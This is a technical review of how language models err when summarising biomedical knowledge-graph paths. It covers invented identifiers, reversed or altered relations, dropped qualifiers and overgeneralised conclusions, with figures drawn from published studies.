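Models vary widely in how often they treat invented names as real. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to answer that a species was unknown. Overall, 33.6% of answers treated the species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-5 answered correctly 97.5% of the time. The researchers supplied the false names, so the test does not measure how often models invent names themselves.

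### Why codes are harder than gene symbols

Nothing in the way a model generates text forces an identifier to match a database entry. How often a model gets one right depends partly on the identifier. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, distinguish identifiers that resemble the names they stand for from arbitrary codes. The symbol TP53 abbreviates "tumor protein p53", so a model can often work it out. Nothing about the word "tremor" suggests HP:0001337, its code in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of signs and symptoms, so the model has to remember it. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without any lookup:

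| Vocabulary | Example | Name to identifier | Identifier to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbols | tumor protein p53, TP53 | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| Gene Ontology, parts of the cell | nucleus, GO:0005634 | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | tremor, HP:0001337 | 8.8% | 0.2% |

Some codes also appear far less often than others in training data. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on the codes of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms. Both models got about 9% of the HPO codes and 17–18% of the Gene Ontology codes right. A model can learn a lot about a symptom without learning its code, because an HPO term appears on average 30,903 times in the PubMed Central archive of papers and its code only 1.1 times.

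Many terms in these ontologies are unused, meaning that curators had not attached them to any disease or protein. The models gave the right code for these terms less than once in 200 attempts. Unused terms made up 40% of the HPO set and 54% of the Gene Ontology set, which probably explains why GPT-4o scored only 17.8% on the Gene Ontology here but 35.6% in the other study. That study tested 1,839 terms, almost exactly the number of used terms in the larger set.

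Extra training helps only with the codes it covers. Pericharla and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 Gene Ontology terms and their codes, and it learned 77% of the codes in that set that it had previously got wrong. For terms outside the training set, it corrected 0.7% of its answers but changed 1.8% from right to wrong.

If a path gives the model an HPO code instead of a name, the model has to translate the code itself. GPT-4o did this correctly for about 2 codes in 1,000. Models probably do better with widely used codes. In *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025) gave models disease codes from ICD-9, an older hospital vocabulary, and asked for treatments. Given only the code, GPT-4o listed at least one treatment from the reference graph for 63% or 77% of 30 diseases, depending on the prompt's wording. When the prompt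 also named the disease, it did so for 97%. That prompt also asked for a different output format, so the name may not account for the whole gain.

Gene symbols are easy to confuse because one gene can have several symbols and one symbol can belong to several genes. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) gives the example of TFA, the official symbol of one gene and an alias of another. When a question used TFA as the alias and asked for the official symbol, the model Qwen sent a correct query to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. The results listed the gene officially named TFA first and the intended gene further down, and Qwen chose the wrong gene.

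Outdated gene aliases can also lead a system to the wrong gene. In an example from *BioHarness* (2026), a literature search for AGTIL, an old alias of the gene ASIP, kept returning unrelated genes. The system found the answer only when it called a tool that converts aliases to official symbols. A summariser that updates an old symbol from memory, without such a tool, could silently replace one gene with another.

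### Right names with invalid codes

In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini generate about 13,000 links between diseases and drugs, symptoms or genes, with an identifier for every term. They supplied no data except an example of the format, so the models generated everything from memory.

Most of the names ChatGPT used were real. With synonyms counted, the matching ontologies contained at least 97% of the disease names and 91% of the drug names. They contained 80% of the gene names and 61% of the symptoms. The symptom figure is poor evidence of invention because ChatGPT often used everyday phrases, such as "facial redness", that the symptom ontology does not list.

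The identifiers were much less reliable. Hamed and colleagues call them "often invalid or redundant" but give no rate. Wrong codes are also easy for people to miss. The paper's main text gives DOID:10763 as the code for hypertension, but its reference list labels the same code "lung cancer".

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models invent codes in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They gave hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors, and asked for codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. Without lookup, 11–19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the US edition. Counting each distinct code once raised the range to 19–55%, because the models repeated invented codes less often than real ones.

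In one set-up, the researchers marked the phrases that needed codes, so that the models only had to choose the codes:

| Model | Nonexistent code | Real but wrong code | Right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

A program that only checked whether each code exists would catch between a fifth and a third of the wrong ones. The figures for real but wrong codes are the least certain. Born and colleagues work at Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they acknowledge that using a commercial engine to help annotate the reference data favours their own product. A model's code could also count as wrong merely for being slightly broader or narrower than the reference, a problem that does not affect the figures for nonexistent codes.

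Nearly all the nonexistent codes were malformed. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and the models usually got it wrong, so software can reject these codes without consulting the database. Checking the digit does not catch the roughly 4–5% of distinct codes that were real but retired, or the codes that came from editions belonging to a single organisation, such as the UK's National Health Service or the US company Kaiser Permanente.

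GPT-5.2 also tended to give codes from the wrong vocabulary. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it sometimes gave the correct code from LOINC, a vocabulary of laboratory tests, and sometimes the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. All three models invented the most codes for short blood-test abbreviations like MCV.

A concept's frequency in clinical notes made almost no difference (a correlation of −0.04). Hier and colleagues found that exposure matters most, but they measured exposure by how often the identifiers themselves appear in papers. A blood test can appear in every patient's notes without its SNOMED code.

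Database lookup almost eliminated nonexistent codes. For each phrase, a search tool gave the model the five SNOMED entries with the closest names, and the model picked one. GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model produced one. Accuracy was still poor, so a code's validity is weak evidence that it is the right code. The F1 score was 19–23%, compared with 44–61% in a similar set-up without lookup, although a second measure, based on how well the labelled text overlapped with the reference, rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. The researchers did not tune the search tool, and a better one might change the result considerably.

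All of these rates are for codes that a model had to remember or look up. A summariser whose prompt contains the identifiers only has to copy them, which should be much easier. If the identifiers aren't in the prompt, the software that holds the graph can add them after the model writes the text.

### Genes added to a list and genes left out

A ranking task lets researchers count added and missing entities exactly, because the prompt fixes which names may appear in the answer. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, gave models lists of 5 to 100 genes and asked them to rank the genes by how well each might explain a patient's symptoms. They used Falcon 180B and the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their simple prompt asked only for a ranking, while their detailed prompt explained how to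 rank and showed the answer format.

| Model | Symptoms supplied as | Prompt | Lists with genes missing | Lists with genes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | free text | simple | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | free text | detailed | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Falcon 180B | free text | simple | 44.0% | 6.8% |
| Falcon 180B | free text | detailed | 12.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 | free text | simple | 42.0% | 0.8% |
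| GPT-4 | free text | detailed | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | ontology terms | simple | 14.5–15.4% | 1.6–1.8% |
| GPT-4 | ontology terms | detailed | 24.7–25.0% | 2.8–3.7% |

Kafkas and colleagues conclude that ontology-based input led to fewer of these errors than free text. Their figures support this only for missing genes under the simple prompt. Under the detailed prompt, GPT-4 left genes out of about 25% of its lists when given ontology terms and 15% when given free text. Under the simple prompt, it added genes slightly more often with ontology terms. The comparison is also weak because the two kinds of input described different patients from different databases. The models also received the ontology terms as ordinary words, without their codes, so the ontology-based input was closer to free text than its name suggests.

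All three models added genes more often with the detailed prompt, even though it instructed them to include only the supplied genes. That instruction may not have caused the increase, because the same prompt also instructed the models to consider animal studies and gene function, either of which could have led them to add other genes.

The rates are per list, so the error rate per gene could be far lower, and the rate for a path of four entities would probably be far lower too. The models are also three years old, and the newer large models that Kochelka and colleagues tested rarely added anything to the triples they were given.

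### Names that look alike

Kafkas and colleagues also examined the reasons GPT-4 gave for its top candidates in 32 families with undiagnosed genetic diseases. One explanation cited a "TOR3A syndrome" with symptoms like the patient's. The researchers found no such syndrome in the literature, but a gene with a similar name and function, TOR1A, is associated with a movement disorder. Another linked deafness to the gene MYH4 instead of MYH14.

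In another case, which similar names do not explain, GPT-4 claimed that the gene SMPD3 is associated with Legg–Perthes disease, a childhood hip disorder that can limit growth. The researchers found no such link, although mice without a working copy of the gene are abnormally short. All three claims resemble facts, so someone with only a rough knowledge of the field might well believe them.

Such blends are a risk in graph paths because related genes often have similar symbols and overlapping functions. For example, the genes PRKAA1 and PRKAA2 encode two versions of AMPK's main subunit, and a model could easily attribute findings about one to the other.

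The best figures on mix-ups between similar names come from radiology. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained small open models on German reports of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Radiologists checked 100 summaries from each of the four best models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) against the original findings and found hallucinations in 23–25% of them. Of the hallucinations, 44.7% gave the wrong side of the body and 30.7% gave the wrong vessel.

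The researchers suggest that the models combine "left", "right" and vessel names wrongly because the reports repeat them so often, and that short segment names such as M1, A1 and P2 make this worse. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the errors. For example, one Mistral summary described the pericallosal artery and an A1 segment, neither of which the report mentioned.

These rates probably overstate the risk for graph paths. The input was long prose full of competing names, whereas a short path usually mentions each entity once or twice. The models were also small and compressed to save memory. A closer parallel would be a prompt with many paths through the same gene family, such as the nine paths that Translator found for etoposide if they ran through similar proteins. A check for names that are missing from the data would not catch every error of this type, because when a report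 mentions both sides, a summary can name the wrong one using only words from the report.

### Fabrications in drug repurposing

In *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing*, Mou, Tian and colleagues (2026) list the fabrications most likely to mislead drug-repurposing teams: a link between a drug and a protein it does not act on, a signalling pathway that nobody has observed, and references or PubMed numbers that do not exist or belong to other papers. They give no rates for these errors, but note that a team that believes an invented mechanism may design the wrong experiment or move a poor candidate ahead of a good one. In their view, trusting a confident error usually does more damage than discarding a correct prediction.

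An invented reference would be especially misleading for the third triple of the metformin path, which was text-mined, because a PubMed number would make the weakest step look like the best documented one. Unlike SNOMED codes, PubMed numbers have no check digit, and most numbers in the range already in use belong to a paper. An invented number is therefore likely to lead to a real article on another subject, and a reader would have to open the article to notice the error.

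Invented drug links can also pass automated checks. Hamed and colleagues counted a disease and a drug as a verified pair if both names appeared in the same PubMed abstract, and 90% of ChatGPT's pairs passed this test for 2020–2024. But the sample records in their paper link breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol to carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), zidovudine (an HIV drug) and fluoxetine (an antidepressant), none of which is a standard treatment for any of the three diseases. An abstract about depression in breast cancer patients could be enough to verify a link between fluoxetine and breast cancer, whatever it reported about the drug.

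## Reversed and altered relations

A summary can name only entities from the path and still misstate the relations between them. The table shows four ways this can happen with the metformin path.

| Error | What the path contains | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged subject and object | AMPK decreases activity of mTORC1 | "mTORC1 suppresses AMPK." |
| Changed sign | AMPK decreases activity of mTORC1 | "AMPK activates mTORC1." |
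| Changed strength | mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer | "mTORC1 causes breast cancer." |
| Inference presented as a record | No triple that links metformin to mTORC1 | "The database records that metformin inhibits mTORC1." |

The last error is hard to notice because the claim follows from the path and is probably true.

A single sign error can reverse the conclusion of a path. Each step counts as +1 if the subject raises or promotes the object and −1 if it lowers it, and the product of the steps predicts the effect of the first entity on the last. For the metformin path, this is (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so metformin might hold back breast cancer. If the summary changes any one of the signs, the product becomes +1 and metformin appears to promote the disease. Two sign errors cancel, so a scorer who checks only the conclusion would miss both. The rule is approximate because real pathways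 have feedback loops, and it fails if any step has no sign, as with "affects".

Reversals are easier to spot in some steps than in others. A pharmacologist would find "AMPK increases the activity of metformin" odd, but not "mTORC1 suppresses AMPK", because either protein could plausibly regulate the other. Steps between two proteins or two genes therefore need the most care.

### How wording leads to these errors

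A model can write the second triple as "AMPK suppresses mTORC1" or "mTORC1 is suppressed by AMPK". In the passive version, only "is" and "by" show that AMPK does the suppressing, and a model can lose them when it shortens the sentence or merges it with another. Noun phrases carry even less information about which protein acts on the other. Biologists normally take "AMPK inhibition" to mean that something inhibits AMPK, but a model might also use it to shorten "AMPK's inhibition of mTORC1", and a reader would then think that AMPK was the target.

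Inverse relation names also cause confusion. UMLS, for example, has both "has_causative_agent" and "causative_agent_of". The triples (stroke, has_causative_agent, embolism) and (embolism, causative_agent_of, stroke) express the same fact, but changing only the relation name or only the order of the entities reverses the meaning.

The program that retrieves the path can reverse a relation before the model receives the prompt. A search for a route from a drug to a disease may cross some triples backwards, from object to subject. If the program prints the entities in the order it visited them but keeps the original relation label, the prompt will contain a reversed triple. A model that copies the prompt faithfully will repeat the error.

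Vague labels leave the model to supply a direction or sign. *Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality* (2025), which tested a model on finding the direction of biomedical relations, links many of the model's errors to the labels "Association" and "Bind". One example sentence reports that the production of an inflammatory protein, triggered by TNF-alpha and IL-17A, also involved the signalling protein NF-κB. The reference annotation makes IL-17A the subject and NF-κB the object of an "Association", although the sentence does not explain how one acts on the other. A summariser given this triple could easily write "IL-17A activates NF-κB", which adds a sign and makes the claim stronger.

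### Evidence from the opposite task

Most measurements of these errors come from the opposite task, in which a model extracts triples from text. An extractor has to find the entities, decide whether the text relates them, and choose the relation's label and the order of the entities. A summariser receives all of this in the prompt, so it should make fewer mistakes.

When extracting relations from text, models often infer one merely because two entities appear together, as Ming, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *ANCHOR-RE*. Their system supplied the model with worked examples, database evidence and rules for rejecting doubtful relations, but only 69% of a sample of 500 relations that it extracted from biomedical articles published in 2026 were correct. The error of inferring a relation from co-occurrence mostly disappears in summaries. A summariser cannot make it about neighbours in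 a path, because the graph has already joined them, but it can still make it about entities two or more steps apart, such as metformin and mTORC1.

Interpreting relation labels and keeping roles separate from word order remain difficult when summarizing a graph. Summaries can also contain extraction errors from the graph, because a faithful summary will repeat any triple that a text-mining program reversed.

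The closest evidence on this task comes from non-biomedical triples. The large open models that Kochelka and colleagues tested on them scored close to the maximum for faithfulness, so frequent reversals were probably absent. However, an average score does not separate reversals from other faults.

### GraphMERT: reversals in diabetes papers

*GraphMERT* compares a small model for building knowledge graphs, also called GraphMERT, with Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model. Qwen3-32B read text from PubMed papers on diabetes in 2,000-token chunks and extracted triples using 28 UMLS relations.

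This model, as mentioned earlier, replaced the UMLS meanings of relations with its own. It produced the triple (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area), although a finding site in UMLS is a part of the body. For obesity and diabetes, it proposed seven relations, including "part_of" and "cause_of", when only "associated_with" was valid.

The developers also report that Qwen3-32B "systematically" reversed relations, and they list three examples:

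| Extracted triple | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| cryptogenic stroke, causative_agent_of, paradoxical embolism | The embolism causes the stroke |
| ischemic stroke, cause_of, PS (protein S deficiency) | The deficiency causes the stroke |
| glucocorticoids, has_part, steroidogenesis | Steroidogenesis is the process that produces glucocorticoids |

The first triple would be correct with the label "has_causative_agent". The model may have identified the correct medical relationship but picked the wrong label from an inverse pair. Swapping the entities in the third triple would not make "has_part" correct, so that error is more than a reversal.

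GraphMERT also misstated the strength of some relations. One of its triples lists diabetes as a cause of tuberculosis, but a bacterium causes tuberculosis and diabetes only raises the risk.

The developers do not report how many relations were reversed, and their broader scores cannot replace that count. When Qwen3-32B judged whether its own triples used the relations properly, it rejected 31.4% of them, whereas a Gemini model rejected 0.3%. Qwen3-32B also rejected 34.7% of the triples that the developers had taken from UMLS. Because it rejected a larger share of this reference data than of its own output, its judgments are a poor guide to how often that output was wrong.

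### An audit of 6,014 triples

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, found far fewer errors. Their system, DualGraph, searches the web, stores what it finds as a knowledge graph, and writes research reports. They examined all 6,014 triples it extracted in the first round of 100 research tasks. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Fault | Share of triples | Approximate number |
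|---|---|---|
| Related to the evidence but not stated in it | 1.48% | 89 |
| No basis in the evidence | 0.65% | 39 |
| Direction or meaning distorted | 0.27% | 16 |
| All faults | 2.40% | 144 |

One triple reversed cause and effect by using "exacerbates" to link the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media to legal barriers for transgender people. After further searches, the system changed the relation to "results from" and kept the entities in the same order. Shi and colleagues do not say who judged the triples or how strictly.

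### Why the two results differ

The relation labels probably explain much of the gap. DualGraph's labels, such as "exacerbates" and "results from", are ordinary phrases that the model seems to have generated itself. Qwen3-32B had to fit every finding into 28 fixed labels, some of which were easy to confuse.

Results on three biomedical test sets show how much scores can vary with the task. With direct prompting, the same model in the study by Ming and colleagues reached these F1 scores:

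| Test set | Relations | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SemRepGS | varied biomedical relations based on UMLS | 0.654 |
| DDI | interactions between drugs | 0.769 |
| ChemProt | effects of chemicals on proteins | 0.937 |

The test sets also contain different texts, so the relations may not account for the whole difference. The ChemProt score is mildly reassuring about signs, because the set's standard categories separate activators from inhibitors, and a model that often confused the two would have scored lower. It provides little evidence about reversals, since the chemical always comes first.

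The domain and the input differed too. Papers on diabetes are full of abbreviations such as "PS", whereas DualGraph worked on general research topics. DualGraph also extracted its triples from a model's short summaries of the relevant parts of each web page, which are easier to interpret than 2,000 tokens of a scientific paper.

The two teams also used different scoring criteria. Shi and colleagues checked whether the evidence supported a triple, while the GraphMERT team also checked whether the triple fit the definitions in UMLS. If a paper reported high rates of diabetes in cities, the evidence might support the "urban area" triple, but the triple still wouldn't fit the UMLS definitions.

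The error rate also depends on how many relations have a direction that can be reversed. If only a third of the 6,014 triples had a direction, and all 16 distorted triples were among them, the error rate for directed relations would be about 0.8%.

Some scoring methods count reversed relations as correct. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) used a list of synonyms so that a model would not lose marks for wording a relation differently. The list treats "located_in_admin" and "contains_admin" as equivalent, although they are inverses, so a model could get credit for an answer meaning that Paris contains France. Jourlin built the list from relations that an early version of the system had confused. The F1 score rose from 0.26 in that version to 0.70 in a later one, but the later version also had a better prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came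 from lenient scoring.

Finally, DualGraph ran on different models, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, which are probably stronger than Qwen3-32B. In GraphMERT's separate test of whether the source text supported each triple, 79.4% of triples from the larger model Grok 4 Fast passed, against 40.2% for Qwen3-32B.

Neither result gives an error rate for summaries. A summariser that receives relations as plain verbs with a clear direction is closer to DualGraph's situation. One that receives raw UMLS labels has to interpret them, as Qwen3-32B did, and will probably reverse more relations.

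### The "reversal curse"

The developers of GraphMERT describe Qwen3-32B's reversals as consistent with the "reversal curse", a term Berglund, Tong and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper subtitled "LLMs trained on 'A is B' fail to learn 'B is A'". For example, a model might learn in training that a certain drug is the first treatment for a rare disease, but fail to name the drug when asked about the disease.

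The reversal curse is a failure of recall, so it does not by itself explain why a model would misread a triple in its prompt, where both entities are already given. The curse also leaves a model unable to produce a true statement, whereas a model that reverses a relation produces a false one.

A better parallel is that GPT-4o was much better at turning gene names into symbols than the reverse. But the reversal curse may be only part of the reason, because full names are longer and harder to reproduce exactly.

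### Small and large models

Larger models seem to make fewer direction errors, but the evidence is limited. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared models on relations between methods, tasks and datasets in language-processing papers. The small model, RE-SciBERT, has fewer than a billion parameters. The larger ones, which include versions of T5 and LLaMA2, have 3 to 8 billion, which is still small by current standards. All of them had extra training on the task.

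Zhang and Zhang tested direction using pairs of entities in reversed order, for relations such as "part-of". On abstracts, T5 and LLaMA2 made fewer direction errors than RE-SciBERT. On full papers, LLaMA2-Chat made the fewest.

LLaMA2-Chat's result may partly reflect a tendency to predict few relations. The right answer for a reversed pair was probably "no relation", so a model that rarely predicted relations could score well. On full papers, LLaMA2-Chat missed about twice as many real relations as T5 (229.8 against 113.6 on average). A summariser cannot leave out relations in this way if its prompt requires it to report every step.

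One of their examples resembles the problem with passive sentences because the better method comes last. The text says that a method called Struct-LP improved on the baseline, "but not as well as G-Re-Rank". RE-SciBERT found no relation between the two methods, while T5 correctly identified a directed comparison. However, T5's explanation says only that the text compares the two, not which did better, so it is weak evidence that T5 understood the direction.

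A model's size alone is not enough for it to learn an unfamiliar set of relations. GPT-5 mini, which had examples in its prompt but no extra training, reached an F1 score of 0.24 on the abstracts, compared with 0.74 for T5. These scores are weak evidence about errors in the direction of relations, though, because about 90% of the pairs were unrelated and GPT-5 mini predicted far too many relations.

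### Describing each triple in words

Asking a model to describe a relation in words before it writes the triple may reduce reversals. In *DocIE@XLLM25*, Popovič, Kangen and colleagues (2025) extracted triples from Wikipedia abstracts with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that it often swapped subject and object. They then prompted the model to describe each relation in a sentence first. They observed that this made the triples more accurate, but they give no figures.

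The researchers also used the descriptions to check the triples. In a second prompt, they asked the model whether each triple matched its description, and if one did not, they discarded every triple with that relation from the document. This check would miss an error that appeared in both the triple and its description, which could happen if the model misread the article.

A developer could have the model write the supporting triple beside each sentence of a path summary, and a program could then compare that triple with the path. But the model could copy the triple correctly and still reverse the relation in the sentence, so the sentence would need its own check.

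## Missing steps, conditions and evidence

A summary can name the right entities and relate them correctly but still mislead by leaving something out. In the metformin path, the third triple has the qualifier "text-mined from cell-line studies". Software can remove that qualifier when preparing the prompt, or the model can drop it when shortening the text.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Record in the graph | mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer (text-mined from cell-line studies) |
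| Prompt without the qualifier | mTORC1 → contributes to → breast cancer |
| Summary | "mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer, so metformin may slow the disease in patients." |

The record concerns cells grown in a laboratory, but the summary is about patients. A drug can slow the growth of cells in a dish at doses that no patient could tolerate.

A better instruction might help if the model dropped a qualifier, but no instruction can restore one that the software removed. Models can also skip whole steps, as they did on the long paths in HypoKG. A missing condition is harder to notice than a missing step because the sentence around it still looks complete.

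### What software removes before the model writes

Software can lose context when it builds the graph, as well as when it strips qualifiers from a path. *Data Overdose?* (2025) gives the example of the triple (subtle biomarkers, have been identified by, researchers), which omits that researchers had previously overlooked these biomarkers. The paper adds a fourth field for context, but a language model writes that field, and the model can introduce errors of its own. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) instead goes back to related source sentences, and its prompt allows a new triple only if a phrase in those sentences supports it.

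Software can also remove whole findings. The tool that extracted relations for DrugReX, the drug-repurposing system of Huang and colleagues, has separate labels for negated relations, such as NEG_INHIBITS for a drug that does not inhibit a protein. The team excluded all negated relations from the graph to keep the relation types concise and reduce conflicts. If papers disagreed about whether a drug inhibits a protein, the graph would contain only the positive findings. A summary would then make the evidence look unanimous, and comparing the summary with the graph would not reveal the problem.

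### DrugReX: source sentences or relation types

Huang and colleagues also tested what a prompt needs to contain. They had GPT-4 write a hypothesis about how each of ten candidate drugs might treat Alzheimer's disease. The prompts with graph data included the relations that connected the drug to the disease through proteins, symptoms and molecular functions, except any that already recorded the drug as a treatment. The project's domain experts then scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how informative, detailed and logical its mechanism was.

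| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 source sentences behind the relations | 3.7 |
| The same kind of sentences, mixed with an equal number of unrelated ones | 3.4 |
| Names of the drug and disease, plus a search engine for research papers | 3.0 |
| Names of the drug and disease only | 2.2 |
| Relation types, mixed with unrelated relations | 1.9 |

The relation types, which resemble the bare triples in many path-summary prompts, helped no more than the two names alone (the difference between 1.9 and 2.2 is not significant). The unrelated relations probably don't explain the low score, because GPT-4 cited none of them and adding unrelated sentences to the other prompt made no significant difference.

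The lowest-rated texts, which the model wrote from relation types, had the most accurate citations. The experts judged 96.9% of these citations correct, compared with 93.0% when the model worked from sentences. The model was therefore not misreading the relations either.

The texts about phenserine, one of the ten drugs, show what the relation types left out. Given the source sentences, GPT-4 wrote that the drug reduced amyloid-beta, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, "in cell culture, mice, and humans". Given the relation types, it wrote only that phenserine inhibits amyloid-beta. The sentences also described increased doublecortin immunoreactivity, a staining signal associated with new neurons, in part of the mouse brain. The relation types reduced this to phenserine "stimulates immunoreactivity", without naming the protein or the animal. GPT-4 then treated this laboratory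 measurement as a drug effect, suggesting that stimulating immunoreactivity might help treat the disease.

The scores are weaker evidence about qualifiers. The scale rewarded detail, which source sentences provide, and the experts did not count how many conditions each text kept. The study also covered only ten drugs and used GPT-4, an old model. A newer model might write better hypotheses from relation types, but these don't include the species used in an experiment, so the model could name it only by recalling the paper or guessing.

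### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Models also drop conditions they have been given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary science journals. The other 600 summarised 100 full medical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All ten now have successors.

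Two researchers coded the conclusions of each text for three kinds of generalisation. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Restricted conclusion | Generalised conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generic claim, with no quantity | "40 of the 60 patients responded." | "Patients respond to the drug." |
| Present tense | "The drug lowered blood pressure." | "The drug lowers blood pressure." |
| Recommendation | "The drug lowered blood pressure." | "Doctors should consider the drug." |

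A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one such conclusion. The researchers checked only whether the original made the broader claim, not whether the claim was true. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them again and agreed closely (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. They were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Some summaries narrowed a claim instead, but this was much rarer.

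In one example, the original text reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, all of which a graph would store as qualifiers or separate triples.

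For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the model summaries with ones that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the expert summaries contained one, that odds ratio would mean about 76% of the model summaries did, which is less than twice the expert rate. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but they are a demanding comparison, because a press office or marketing department might generalise far more.

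### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. The simple one only asked for a summary. The systematic one also told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved results in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

The accuracy prompt made generalised conclusions more likely. Its regression coefficient was 0.640, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.640, or about 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). At that ratio, a model that generalised in half of its summaries without the accuracy prompt would do so in about 66% of them with it. The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall.

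The results for the 100 medical abstracts varied widely between models. Each figure is the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the share of original abstracts with one, which was 20%. DeepSeek's figure of 26%, for instance, means that 46% of its summaries had a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
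| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, as an untested idea, that this resembles "ironic rebound" in people, who think of a pink elephant more often when they try not to. The accuracy prompt may instead have produced longer summaries. A single generalised conclusion counted against a summary, so longer summaries had more chances to include one, and the regression did not control for length. Neither explanation accounts for the improvement in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

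They also suggest a broader reason that models generalise, which is that the people who rate answers in training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones to cautious ones. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated generic scientific claims higher than both laypeople and experts did, so models may also use such claims because they overrate their credibility.

### Temperature

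Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, with almost no randomness at 0. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a low temperature for high-stakes summaries, although only 400 of their summaries used temperature 0.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found the opposite in a related test of whether models keep a sentence's certainty when rewriting it. Temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9–20%, mostly towards greater confidence. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right, but together they give little reason to rely on temperature. Users also cannot always set it. GPT-5's temperature is fixed, for example, according to *Clinical Accuracy and Safety Concerns Following GPT-5 Public Demonstration in Cancer Care*.

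### What counts as an overgeneralisation

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that Peters and Chin-Yee measured changes in wording rather than exaggeration. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and authors routinely make stronger claims in their discussion sections. Readers may also want a summary to explain what a result means. The coding scheme gives changing "lowered" to "lowers" the same weight as adding an unsupported recommendation, and it doesn't distinguish reasonable inferences from reckless ones.

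Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a generalisation can be justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for new inferences. That is the right standard for a report of database records, because a curator needs to know what the record contains, even if a broader claim would be reasonable.

The study's coding scheme would not work on graph paths, however, because triples are already generic claims in the present tense. "AMPK decreases activity of mTORC1" contains no quantity, sample or date, so both the path and a summary that repeated it exactly would count as generalised. The change from "in these cells, we observed" to "contributes to" usually happens when someone builds the graph. The study's percentages therefore don't apply to path summaries, but these summaries probably also omit doses, populations and comparisons, at least when the prompt includes them.

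### Newer models

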